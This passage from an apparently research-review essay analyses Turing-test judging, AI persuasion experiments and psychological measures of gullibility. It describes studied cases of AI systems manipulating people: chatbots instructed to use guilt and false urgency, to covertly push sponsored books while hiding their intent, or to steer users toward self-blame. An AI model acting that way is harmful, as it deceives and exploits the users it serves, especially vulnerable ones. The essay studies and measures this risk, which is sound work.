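| o1-Pro | 21% | 83% | 3% |
| o1-Pro, with instructions to avoid known clues | 26% | 100% | 0% |

One expert accounts for most of the rise in the last two rows. This judge had caught 93% of the earlier machine-written articles, but took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used plenty of both. Each row covers 30 machine-written articles, so bad luck does not explain the rise. The majority vote stayed accurate because the other experts relied on different clues, such as invented names or quotations that all sounded alike.

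In the last row, the same 150 verdicts give a fooling rate of 26%, 100% or 0%, depending on how they are summarised. A panel of experts needs retesting whenever a new kind of model appears, because a judge's record against older models may not predict how well that judge detects the new kind.

### Why most readers do little better than chance

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Its 1,054 participants rated pieces of news on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and their average ratings for human and machine texts were about the same. This is compatible with Russell and colleagues' results, because their non-experts were also near chance and a few dozen experts among 1,054 readers would hardly change the average.

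The evidence for chance performance is also weaker than the number of participants suggests. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, so only about 46 of the 2,318 ratings can have been of human texts. The totals also work out at about two ratings per person, which contradicts the article's stated minimum of five. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, used equal numbers of human and machine texts, and their 214 participants were right about 59% of the time, which is probably a better estimate for untrained readers.

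Loth and colleagues also sorted their participants into "Skeptics", who gave low ratings to everything, and "Believers", who gave high ones. The two groups differ in response bias, but not necessarily in sensitivity. The clustering method will divide any set of people into two groups when set to produce two, so these may just be two halves of a continuum.

When nearly every text is machine-written, a suspicious person will look skilled. That could explain why people who said they knew a lot about fake news were more accurate in this study. *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem, because it showed 390 Japanese adults seven machine texts and one human one. It grouped people by how they explained their verdicts. Those who looked for overall patterns did better than those who relied on intuition,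 wording or sentence structure, but even they were near chance. The texts probably did contain clues to their source, since *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (2025) found that statistical analysis of style could identify machine authorship in Japanese.

Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help judges much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. Psychotherapists could not tell machine advice from an expert's, and small groups of running coaches and surgeons had similar trouble with training plans and research abstracts, respectively.

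Insiders may do better when they can ask questions. Segersven and Henttonen mention a Turing test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

### Can judges learn?

The experts in Russell and colleagues' experiment had picked up their skill through work, but they may also have had a talent for it. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can learn the skill. Its 254 participants were Czech speakers, mostly young and highly educated. GPT-4o had continued a range of Czech texts from their first 500 words. In each of 17 pairs, participants saw about 100 words of GPT-4o's continuation beside about 100 words of the original, and chose the one a human had written. A random half found out after every pair whether they had been right.

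People with feedback were right 65% of the time and people without it 55%. The gap grew during the session. The feedback group's accuracy rose from about 53% at the start to about 75% at the end, according to the fitted trend, though nobody told them what to look for. The journal version, *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, reports the same results.

Feedback also corrected misplaced confidence. Without it, people did worst when they were most certain, scoring below 50%. Many seem to have assumed the more readable text was the human one, and several were wrong almost every time. With feedback, people relied less on that assumption, and it seems nobody was still wrong almost every time. How often people used AI did not predict accuracy in either group, so occasional chatbot use may not teach the skill that editing chatbot prose does.

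#### How much did the Czech judges differ?

Milička and colleagues don't separate skill from luck in the spread of scores, but their confidence intervals allow a rough estimate. For the group without feedback, the interval for the mean runs from 52.0% to 58.7%. With about 127 people, this implies a standard deviation of about 19 points between individual scores, assuming that the interval reflects variation between people, as its width suggests. Luck alone would produce about 12 points over 17 pairs. Removing it leaves

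√(19² − 12²) ≈ 15 points

The same calculation gives about 10 points for the group with feedback. The 15-point figure is close to the 17 points from the Finnish Turing test but is better evidence of real differences between judges, because each Czech judge saw a random selection of pairs.

If judges' true rates of being fooled followed a bell curve, the most easily fooled tenth would have mistaken the machine's text for the human's roughly 70% of the time without feedback and a little over 50% with it. The mean fell less, from 45% to 35%. On this estimate, feedback helped the worst judges most, which fits the finding that no judges were consistently wrong once they had feedback. Training judges before a test should therefore lower the mean and narrow the gap between the mean and the most easily fooled judges.

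### Should the judges be experts?

In a dialogue by Cicero, a character called Lucullus makes an early case for experts. He says that eggs look identical to most people, but experienced chicken farmers can tell them apart. The eggs are therefore distinguishable. By the same reasoning, if a machine fools the public but not experienced editors, its success shows only that the public lacks practice.

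If a company releases a model and never changes it, the model's win rate will probably fall as people get used to its habits. It might pass a Turing test in its first year and fail in its fifth. Expert judges would fail it from the start, so the result of a test that uses them depends more on the model and less on when the test is held.

Cicero replied to Lucullus that a skill few people can acquire is little help to everyone else. This is also the main argument for using ordinary judges. Someone who meets a chatbot on a dating site doesn't have five professional editors to consult, and at the rate Russell and colleagues paid, those editors would cost $10 per article. Machine judges are far cheaper, and Desai and colleagues put the cost of one at $27 per 1,000 documents. But a person has to be suspicious before they think of using one.

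Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines, and *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) suggests two reasons. Experts may refuse to see intelligence in anything whose workings they can explain. If a machine passed with ordinary judges, that would also be a sign of a wider change in how the public sees machines.

The first worry is serious if judges have to decide whether a machine thinks. It is easier to handle when they only have to say which partner is the machine, because an expert who is prejudiced against machines will also reject a lot of humans. Russell and colleagues' experts rarely rejected humans. Tests must still include real people, because some of them do badly too. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) quotes Warwick and Shah, who ran Turing tests, as saying that "many humans would fail" one.

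Using expert judges seems right for testing a claim that nobody can tell a machine from a person, and machine judges now belong on the panel too. Ordinary judges are still the right choice for estimating how many people a machine would deceive.

Experts can still notice differences that have little to do with humanlikeness. GPT-5's punctuation helped to identify it in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but few people would say that more commas make an answer less human. A researcher could check how much such clues matter by matching the two answers' typos and punctuation and rerunning the test.

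## Persuasion and manipulation experiments

Persuasion experiments are often much larger than Turing tests, but they reveal less about individuals. Researchers usually look for differences between people by comparing average effects across groups, such as old and young. The largest recent experiments found only modest differences between groups. This may be because most people are about equally persuadable, or because the most persuadable people are scattered across all the groups or never took part.

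### An AI advantage in 49 groups

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In the first two of the four experiments, which were about UK policies, the AI raised agreement by 13.9 points relative to a neutral chat. Random members of the public raised it by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3, or by 9.7 after coaching that let them practise against the AI.

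The researchers then checked whether the AI's lead depended on who was listening. They pooled the first two experiments and split the listeners in 14 preplanned ways, using demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which gave 49 groups. The AI's lead over the human persuaders ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points and was statistically significant in 45 groups. If that range covers all 49, the AI had an estimated lead of at least 3.3 points in the other four too, but those estimates were too imprecise to be significant.

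Part of the range is due to chance. Judging from the published margins of error, a group containing a quarter of the conversations would have a standard error of a little under one point. With 49 groups of that size, the highest and lowest would typically differ by three or four points even if the true lead were the same in all of them. The observed gap is 5.7 points, but some of the groups are probably smaller and would vary more by chance, so the true differences may be small.

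After a correction for the number of tests, only two of the 14 characteristics significantly changed the AI's lead. The lead was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of prior agreement with the policy and 3.7 at the 75th. It was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

Prior agreement is not a stable sign of gullibility. People who already support a policy have less room to move up the scale, but they may oppose the next policy, so the most persuadable people would differ from policy to policy. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various kinds of human persuader.

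All the subgroup figures compare the AI with human persuaders. They don't show the AI's total effect in each subgroup, which someone asking who is at risk needs to know. Suppose the AI moves older people by 20 points and younger people by 8, while human persuaders move them by 14 and 2. The AI's lead is six points in both groups, although it moves older people two and a half times as far. The main article gives the AI's total effect only as an average over everyone, so even if the AI's lead were the same in every group, readers couldn't tell how much its total effect varies.

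The average also doesn't show who stays persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That could be because everyone kept about a seventh of their original shift, or because about one person in seven kept all of it and the rest kept none.

### What pooling three countries hides

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They then either read a set of one-sided cards or talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to steer them towards one option. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other, they gave it the same goal but did not instruct it to manipulate.

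The researchers counted the people whose beliefs were strengthened or flipped, rather than averaging the shifts. A belief counted as strengthened if someone who already leaned towards the promoted option, or had no preference, moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. It counted as flipped if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. Counting people seems closer to what matters for the easily influenced, but the thresholds have odd effects. For example, a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but a move from 5 to 45 does not.

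The table shows how many people strengthened their beliefs after reading the cards or talking with the version that had manipulative instructions.

| Domain | Cards | AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 56% | 1.46 |
| Finance | 17% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Health | 58% | 59% | 1.04 |

People who talked with the AI strengthened their beliefs more often about health than about finance. But the cards worked just as well in health, so the AI had almost no effect there despite the higher rate.

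Akbulut and colleagues calculated the odds ratios over all three countries together. To compare countries, they combined the AI and card groups and tested whether outcome rates differed. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 tests. The UK and the US differed from each other in five of 12 tests, according to the full list of results. Because these tests combined the groups, they can't show whether the AI was more effective in one country than in another, although Akbulut and colleagues describe the pattern as a difference in efficacy.

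Four imaginary countries illustrate the problem. In each country, about a third of people read cards and the rest talk with the AI, as in the real experiments.

| Country | Act after cards | Act after AI | Combined rate | AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 26% | 24% | 6 points |
| B | 50% | 56% | 54% | 6 points |
| C | 40% | 40% | 40% | none |
| D | 20% | 50% | 40% | 30 points |

A test of combined rates would easily distinguish A from B, even though the AI has the same effect in both, but would show no difference between C and D, where the effects are 30 points apart.

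Combined rates can differ for many reasons. In the policy and health experiments, participants in India were more likely than the others to make a commitment, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. They may have been more open to persuasion in general, or more willing to agree to requests. The tasks also differed by country. Each version used its own policies, and the safer of the two investment funds gained about 12% in a good year in the Indian version but 8% in the British and American one.

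The pooled figures could hide large differences in the AI's effect. In the policy experiments, 40.3% of people agreed to sign a petition after talking with the AI that had manipulative instructions, compared with 33.6% after reading the cards. Participants in India made up 28% of the total. The pooled result would be the same if the AI had raised signing by about 24 percentage points in India and had no effect anywhere else.

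An odds ratio pooled across countries can also make an effect look smaller than it is in any single country. Suppose 20% of people in one country and 60% in another would act without the AI, and the AI doubles the odds in both. The rates rise to 33% and 75%. For the two countries combined, the rate rises from 40% to 54%, an odds ratio of only 1.8.

Testing whether the AI's effect differs between countries requires comparing the gap between AI and cards in each one, which takes many participants. The policy experiments had 3,603, but for petition signing, this comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between India and the other two countries only if the difference was at least about 11 points. The AI's average effect on signing was about 6 points.

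### Changing minds and prompting action

Which people seem most persuadable can also depend on what researchers measure. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, in which AI systems tried to get UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate page. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

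The researchers varied the AI models and their instructions, and compared how much each version changed opinions with how many signatures it produced. They found no significant correlation across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment (r = 0.05) or across eight persuasion strategies in the second (r = 0.18). With so few versions to compare, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation, and the 95% interval for the second figure runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. But one result suggests that opinions and actions respond to different things. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for producing signatures. It raised signatures by 16 points, compared with 24 for a strategy that could combine all the others.

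These correlations are about methods of persuasion, so they don't show whether the people who change their opinions are also the ones who sign. An exploratory analysis in the same article divided participants by whether they already supported the petition. Opinions shifted mainly among people who were not yet supporters, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who were. This makes sense because supporters have little room to become more favourable but may not have got round to signing, while opponents may soften without being ready to sign.

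If the pattern holds up, which group looks more vulnerable depends on the outcome measured. Opponents will look more vulnerable if researchers ask about opinions, and sympathisers will if they count signatures. The participants in India in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments would also rank differently on measures of belief and action, because they acted more often but strengthened their beliefs less often.

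Averages of actions can hide as much as averages of opinions. In the last experiment comparing AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked with the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than people who had talked with professional fundraisers. The share who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher in the AI group, and the rest of the difference came from larger gifts. Similarly, a fraudster who took a little from many people could have the same average as one who emptied a few accounts.

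### Shoppers, and differences between studies

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 American eBook readers choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers secretly treated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. On an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the chatbot was instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one.

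With a warning and visible "Sponsored" labels, the rate fell to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions lowered the rate to 40.7%, because the chatbot then promoted the books less forcefully. Five AI models from different companies were about equally persuasive.

There is less information about which shoppers were easiest to steer. Salvi and colleagues asked people about their age, education and attitudes to AI, but left for later research the question of whether knowledge of AI offers any protection. Each person chose only one book, so the results can't show whether the chatbot would steer the same people every time. Few people seem to have been on their guard, since only 22% of those the chatbot openly tried to persuade reported noticing any bias.

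Comparing whole studies doesn't fill this gap. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. This is far smaller than the AI lead that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, probably because nine of the 12 results came from GPT-4 or older models.

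About 76% of the variation between the 12 results was beyond what chance would produce. This figure describes differences between studies, which used different models, topics and formats, rather than differences between people. Hölbling and colleagues tested only study features like these as moderators, and none had a significant effect alone. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but a statistical model that fits six numbers to 12 results will often fit this well by chance.

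All seven studies recruited people from online panels, whose members sign up to take part in research for pay. Combining the studies gives a more precise average for such people but no information about anyone else.

### People who never take part

Some experiments deliberately leave out people who might be especially vulnerable. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed either purchases or emotional problems with an AI assistant. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as blaming oneself for a conflict. Some participants had a neutral assistant, while others had one that secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful option, either in its own way or with a list of psychological tactics.

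In the emotional scenarios, people moved towards a harmful option in about 42% of decisions with either manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative assistants and either 28% or 36% with the neutral one (the article gives both figures).

Each participant worked through three scenarios, so the data could show whether the same people were misled repeatedly. The published rates can't show this because they are percentages of decisions, not of participants.

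Sabour and colleagues looked for personal characteristics that predicted harmful shifts. People with lower self-esteem made more of these shifts in the financial scenarios. Unemployed people and those who trusted AI more also made more of them, but those results could be due to chance. The experiment had only about 40 people for each assistant in each domain, so it could reliably detect only strong relationships.

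Before the experiment, the researchers screened out people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to psychological distress. This was surely right, because an assistant that encourages self-blame could seriously harm someone with depression. But it also removed some of the people whose reactions matter most to anyone worried about manipulation. A person can be easily distressed but hard to persuade, so screening distorts the results only to the extent that people vulnerable to distress are also easier to persuade. The finding about self-esteem is weak evidence that some are.

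Even imperfect screening can remove most of the tail. The table shows how the results for the imaginary System B change if screening removes some of the ten easily fooled people from a panel of 100 and no one else.

| Easily fooled people removed | Mean | Top-tenth average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 84% |
| 5 of 10 | 27% | 56% |
| 8 of 10 | 25% | 37% |
| All 10 | 24% | 24% |

When screening removes half of the easily fooled people, the mean falls by 3 points and the tail average by 28. A researcher who checked only the mean might reasonably conclude that the screening made little difference.

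Better statistics can't fix this, because there are no data on the missing people. Suppose a tenth of the population can't take part and everyone else has a fooling rate of 24%. The population's mean must then lie between 22% and 32%, but its top-tenth average could be anywhere from 24% to 100%.

#### What panels leave out

Online panels also exclude people, though less deliberately. Participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment had to be members of the recruitment website Prolific, speak English as a first language, accept studies that involve deception, read eBooks regularly and pass two attention checks. Only 6% were 65 or over. Hackenburg and colleagues also used Prolific, and removed people whom an automatic check flagged as not engaging with the conversation.

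Attention checks remove people who click at random and add noise, but they may also remove people who are confused, exhausted or poor readers, and who might be easy targets for a fraudster. Dropout can also remove easily fooled people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' four experiments, between 3.5% and 5% of people left after meeting their partner but before giving a final answer. That is too few to change the mean much, but 5% of a sample could include half of its most persuadable tenth.

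Panels may also exaggerate persuasion. People who volunteer to discuss politics with a stranger for 15 minutes may be more open to argument than people who would not. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who wouldn't choose to have such conversations may respond differently. Estimates of the mean could therefore be too high or too low. Estimates of the tail are more likely to be too low, because the people missing from panels probably include many who are ill, isolated or unable to use a computer without help.

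### How uneven could the effects be?

The average effects are too large for AI persuasion to work only on a tiny, vulnerable minority. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's promotion raised the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2%, so it must have changed the choices of at least 34% of them. By the same reasoning, the AI in the second petition experiment must have won the signatures of nearly a fifth of the people it talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues' average shift of 13.9 points would require at least 14% of people to move, even if each of them went from one end of the scale to the other. The real share is presumably much higher.

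None of this shows that people are affected equally. Suppose an AI moves a tenth of people by 50 points and everyone else by 10. The average is 14 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Suppose also that the easily moved people make up 15% of the older half of the sample and 5% of the younger half. The average shifts in the two halves are then

older: 10 + 0.15 × 40 = 16 points

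younger: 10 + 0.05 × 40 = 12 points

The groups differ by only 4 points, although individuals differ by 40. A split clearly reveals the easily moved people only if most of them fall on one side and make up a large part of that group. Similar results in 49 groups are therefore good evidence that age, politics and the other measured characteristics don't identify the most persuadable people, but poor evidence that nobody is easily moved. The same applies to an eight-week field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), in which most differences between subgroups were also too small to distinguish from chance.

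Hackenburg and colleagues' data could provide a better test. In their three experiments on policy opinions, 4,055 people had 16,088 conversations, about four each. If some people are much more persuadable than others, those who change their opinions a lot after one conversation with the AI should tend to do so again on a different policy. Neutral chats would show how much of this consistency comes merely from a habit of changing ratings. Order effects would remain a problem, as in any design with repeated exposure.

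The researchers have already done a similar calculation for the human persuaders, each of whom talked to several people. Within each class, persuaders barely differed in skill, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. An equally small standard deviation among the people they talked to would strongly support the view that effects are fairly uniform. The ratings are public, so anyone can calculate it.

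Even that would describe only people who join panels. None of these experiments recruited people because they seemed vulnerable, and Akbulut and colleagues leave the exploitation of vulnerable groups to future research. It is reasonable to say that the measured groups of paid volunteers respond in a "fairly uniform" way on average, but there is no good reason to assume the same of people with dementia, severe depression or a recent bereavement.

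Testing such people need not be dangerous. An experiment that covertly encourages self-blame should exclude anyone it might harm, but a task like choosing an eBook could include many of them, with suitable safeguards for consent, because the worst likely outcome is a book they don't enjoy. Researchers could then see whether the chatbot steers more than 61% of these participants to a sponsored book, the share of ordinary readers who chose one.

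## Psychological measures of who is easily fooled

Researchers who want to test an AI system on easily fooled people first have to find them. Age, illness and circumstances are easy to record, but they are only indirect measures of susceptibility, a person's tendency to be fooled or persuaded. Psychologists have tried to measure susceptibility directly. If it is one stable trait, a short questionnaire could identify a vulnerable subgroup before any test. But if different people fall for scams, believe false news and follow a chatbot's bad advice, each kind of test will need its own way to identify who is vulnerable.

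### Lie detection

Lie detection has been studied the longest. In a typical experiment, people called senders tell truths or lies, often on video, and judges say which is which. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) pooled the results of 24,483 judges. On average, they recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies, so their fooling rate was 53%.

In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo asked whether some people are better than others at judging deception. Raw scores vary a lot, but a typical judge in these experiments gives only about 16 verdicts. With so few verdicts, chance alone would give equally skilled judges scores with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Bond and DePaulo removed the spread due to chance from 247 samples, much as one can for fooling rates, and found that judges' true ability had a standard deviation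 of less than 1 point. If ability follows a bell curve, the best tenth of judges are right at most 56% of the time and the worst tenth at least 52%.

Judges differed more in response bias, meaning their readiness to believe people. Some senders' lies are easier to detect than others', and some senders seem honest whether or not they are lying. How credible the sender seemed affected the verdict more than anything about the judge.

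Judges with the same accuracy can have very different fooling rates, as the imaginary Ruth and Daniel did. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021) reanalysed an experiment large enough to show how much this matters. Fifty people each answered eight questions about subjects such as their favourite holiday destination, and lied in about half of their answers. They all judged one another's answers, which produced 19,348 verdicts, or about 387 per judge. The last column of the table subtracts the variance that luck alone would produce.

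| Measure | Mean | Observed standard deviation | Without luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by judge | 55% | 3 points | about 1.6 points |
| Share of answers believed, by judge | 63% | 9 points | about 8.7 points |
| Accuracy, by sender | 55% | 8 points | about 7.6 points |

The true value behind the 1.6 could be anywhere from 0 to about 2.4, because the published 3 is rounded. Even so, judges clearly differed much more in trust than in skill. The means imply that the average judge believed about 58% of the lies. If judges' rates follow a bell curve, the most easily fooled tenth believed about 73%. These judges were not noticeably worse at telling lies from truths, because they also believed more of the truths. Using a tail average would identify them, but teaching them to spot lies would be the wrong remedy if they are simply more trusting.

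O'Sullivan (2008) objected in *Home Runs and Humbugs* that most of Bond and DePaulo's judges were students watching people tell unimportant lies, so nobody had a real chance to show expertise. The same objection applies to lies about holiday destinations, which give the liar little reason to be nervous. But Levine and colleagues note that accuracy in the 2006 review stayed close to chance regardless of the stakes or the judges' expertise.

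A tiny standard deviation also doesn't rule out rare experts. If one judge in 1,300 were right 90% of the time and everyone else 54%, the standard deviation would be only 1 point. In Russell and colleagues' study, the editors recognised machine-written articles almost perfectly while other readers were guessing, so such experts can exist, at least when there are reliable clues to learn. A few people could likewise be far worse than everyone else without noticeably raising the standard deviation.

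### How many liars does an experiment need?

Levine and colleagues argue that researchers worry too much about the number of judges and too little about the number of senders. They drew thousands of random subsets of the judges and senders in the large experiment and checked how much the results varied. Studies with few senders gave unstable results, because one unusually honest-looking liar could change the average.

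The table's figures show how large the problem is. For an experiment in which J judges each assess the same S senders once,

(standard error)² = judge variance/J + sender variance/S + chance variance/(J × S)

The standard error of average accuracy is about 5.5 percentage points with 1,000 judges and two senders, but only about 2.3 with 50 judges and 20 senders, even though the second design collects half as many verdicts. Even a million judges would barely reduce the first design's error, because nearly all of it comes from having only two senders.

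A single AI system can behave like many different senders, depending on its instructions and the topic. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, giving GPT-4.5 a persona raised its win rate from 36% to 73%, while switching between students and online workers changed it much less. A researcher who tries only one persona therefore learns little about how deceptive the model could be.

Every judge should also face the same senders, so that nobody looks gullible just for meeting the most convincing liars.

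### Who believes false headlines?

People are better at judging headlines than at judging liars. Sultan and colleagues pooled data from 11,561 Americans who made 256,337 decisions, about 22 each. The participants recognised 69% of true headlines and 67% of false ones, so false headlines fooled them about 33% of the time.

Older people were better at telling true headlines from false ones and also leaned towards answering "false", so false headlines should fool them less often. *Educated but easily fooled?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the study, reports that education made no significant difference to people's ability to tell the two apart. Both findings go against common ideas about who is vulnerable. A lab that named older people as its vulnerable subgroup for a headline test would probably report a lower fooling rate for them than for everyone else.

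Old age may still be a risk in some cases. The oldest of the study's three age bands ran from 48 to 88, so it gives little evidence about people in their eighties. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development also notes that, in other research, older adults consistently share more misinformation online. But people can share a story without believing it, and some may come across more misinformation than others. A subgroup of older people might therefore make sense in a test of what people share, but not in a test of what they believe.

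People who scored higher on analytical thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and Democrats were better at it than Republicans. But some influences on belief depend as much on the headline as on the person. The strongest of these was familiarity. People were more likely to think a headline was true if they said they had seen it before. They also tended to believe news that suited their politics, and this tendency was stronger among analytical thinkers, even though they were more accurate overall. Someone could therefore be among the most easily fooled tenth on one set of headlines and do well on another set with a different political slant.

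### A test made of headlines

Researchers can also use headlines to measure individuals. Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023) developed a standard test in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* because research teams had been choosing their own headlines, usually without checking that the scores measured the same thing. They generated false headlines with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and took real ones from sources such as Reuters and the Associated Press. Experts cut 413 candidates to 100, which 409 Americans then sorted into real and fake. The final test has ten real and ten false headlines that separate high scorers from low scorers well. One false headline accuses the government of knowingly spreading disease through the airwaves and the food supply, and another links eye colour to intelligence. A real one reports that a hotel chain will stop putting small bottles in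 its bathrooms.

The average score was 15.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 3.35. The test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, was about 0.79. An individual's score therefore has a margin of error of about 3 points.

A trait also has to be stable over time. When 225 of the participants took the test again eight or nine months later, their two scores correlated at 0.58. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 38% of the people in the lowest tenth on the first test would be there again on the second. The figure would be about 55% if people's true ability had not changed and their scores differed only because of measurement error. So the test measures something fairly stable, but a lab that used last year's scores to choose its vulnerable subgroup would choose many of the wrong people.

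The total score also mixes skill with trust. Someone who scores 15 may have believed half the false headlines, or may have believed none of them and doubted half the real ones. The published standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.09 between the number of real headlines and the number of false headlines that people identified correctly. Skill raises both numbers, but suspicion lowers the first and raises the second, so their effects on the correlation nearly cancel out. Maertens and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for real news, false news and each direction of bias. The false-news score is the most relevant for finding people who are easily fooled.

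#### The probability of a right answer

Maertens and colleagues chose the headlines using item response theory, which places people's ability and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. In their version of the model, the probability that a person classifies a headline correctly is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, measured in standard deviations from the average, and b is the headline's difficulty. The discrimination, a, is how steeply the probability rises for people whose ability is close to that difficulty. The guessing rate, c, is 0.5 because there are two possible answers.

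One false headline claims that officials manipulated share prices to hide scandals. It has a discrimination of 3.50 and a difficulty of 0.53, so for an average person, with θ = 0,

P = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + e^(3.50 × 0.53)) = 0.5 + 0.5/7.39 = 0.57

An average person judges this headline correctly only slightly more often than chance. Someone one standard deviation above average would be right 92% of the time.

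P can't fall below 0.5, however low a person's ability, so the model assumes that the worst performers are guessing. But someone who is convinced that officials cover up scandals may call this headline real nearly every time. For the ten false headlines, the model predicts an average of 8.5 right answers for an average person, 5.3 for a typical member of the lowest tenth and 5.0 for someone with θ = −2.5, who would be in the lowest hundredth. It therefore hardly distinguishes easily fooled people from extremely easily fooled ones. Raw scores can fall below 5, so a researcher interested in the most easily fooled people should use those scores or a model that allows P to fall below 0.5.

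Even belief in false headlines may not be a single tendency. Maertens and colleagues also analysed which of the 100 headlines the same people tended to get right or wrong. The false ones formed two clusters, one of conspiracy theories and the other of claims about science and attacks on left-wingers.

### Asking people about themselves

Scores on the MIST correlated at 0.58 with scores on a set of COVID-19 headlines, and at 0.50 with the ability to recognise manipulative social media posts. These are good results, but all three tasks involve judging short texts in a survey. Questionnaires about a person's character might predict a wider range of behaviour.

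The Gullibility Scale, which Teunisse, Case and colleagues (2020) developed in *I should have known better*, uses 12 self-report statements to measure how persuadable people are and how insensitive they are to signs that someone is untrustworthy. *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* found a reliability of 0.74 for the scale in a large survey of Chinese students.

Scam victims scored higher on the Gullibility Scale than members of a sceptics' society. This is weak evidence that the scale predicts anything, because people may start to call themselves gullible after a scam. George, Teunisse and Case (2020), in *Gotcha! Behavioural validation of the Gullibility Scale*, avoided that problem by giving 219 psychology students the scale six weeks before sending them simulated phishing emails. Students who clicked the link in an email had scored significantly higher than those who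 didn't. The two groups' scores can still overlap a lot when their averages differ significantly, so the scale might miss many people who would click.

Attention checks can screen out easily fooled people as well as careless ones, which removes some victims from studies of fraud. In the Chinese survey, 608 students said they had been victims of telecommunications fraud, but the researchers excluded 199 of them for failing attention checks.

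In *We will make you like our research*, Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) built a longer questionnaire, the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, from existing ones. Its 54 items cover ten characteristics that the researchers expected to matter for fraud. For example, people answer questions about their self-control, whether they consider the long-term consequences of their actions, how much other people's opinions affect what they buy, and whether they seek intense experiences.

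The scale's reliability was about 0.95 in its first sample and 0.82 among 6,609 people who found the survey through a BBC website. High reliability of this kind does not by itself show that the scale measures a single trait, because it also rises with the number of items. With 54 items, a reliability of 0.82 requires an average correlation of only 0.08 between them.

Modic and colleagues asked the BBC readers about ten kinds of scam they might have met in the past three years. Scores on the scale correlated at about 0.25 with how plausible people remembered finding the scams. The scale was worse at explaining who had responded to a scam. Its ten parts, even combined with whether people had found any of the scams plausible, accounted for about 7% of the variation. The figure for who had lost something to a scam was 31%, but mainly because that calculation also included whether people had responded.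 Responding is usually a step towards losing money, so the higher figure is weak evidence about character.

#### What a weak correlation can find

A correlation of 0.25 can be useful for studying the causes of fraud but is poor for picking out individuals. The table is for a lab that gives everyone a questionnaire and names the highest-scoring tenth as its vulnerable subgroup, assuming that judges' true fooling rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 18 points.

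| Correlation between questionnaire and fooling rate | Subgroup's fooling rate | Share of the most easily fooled tenth in the subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 38% | 19% |
| 0.50 | 46% | 32% |
| 0.75 | 54% | 51% |
| 1 | 62% | 100% |

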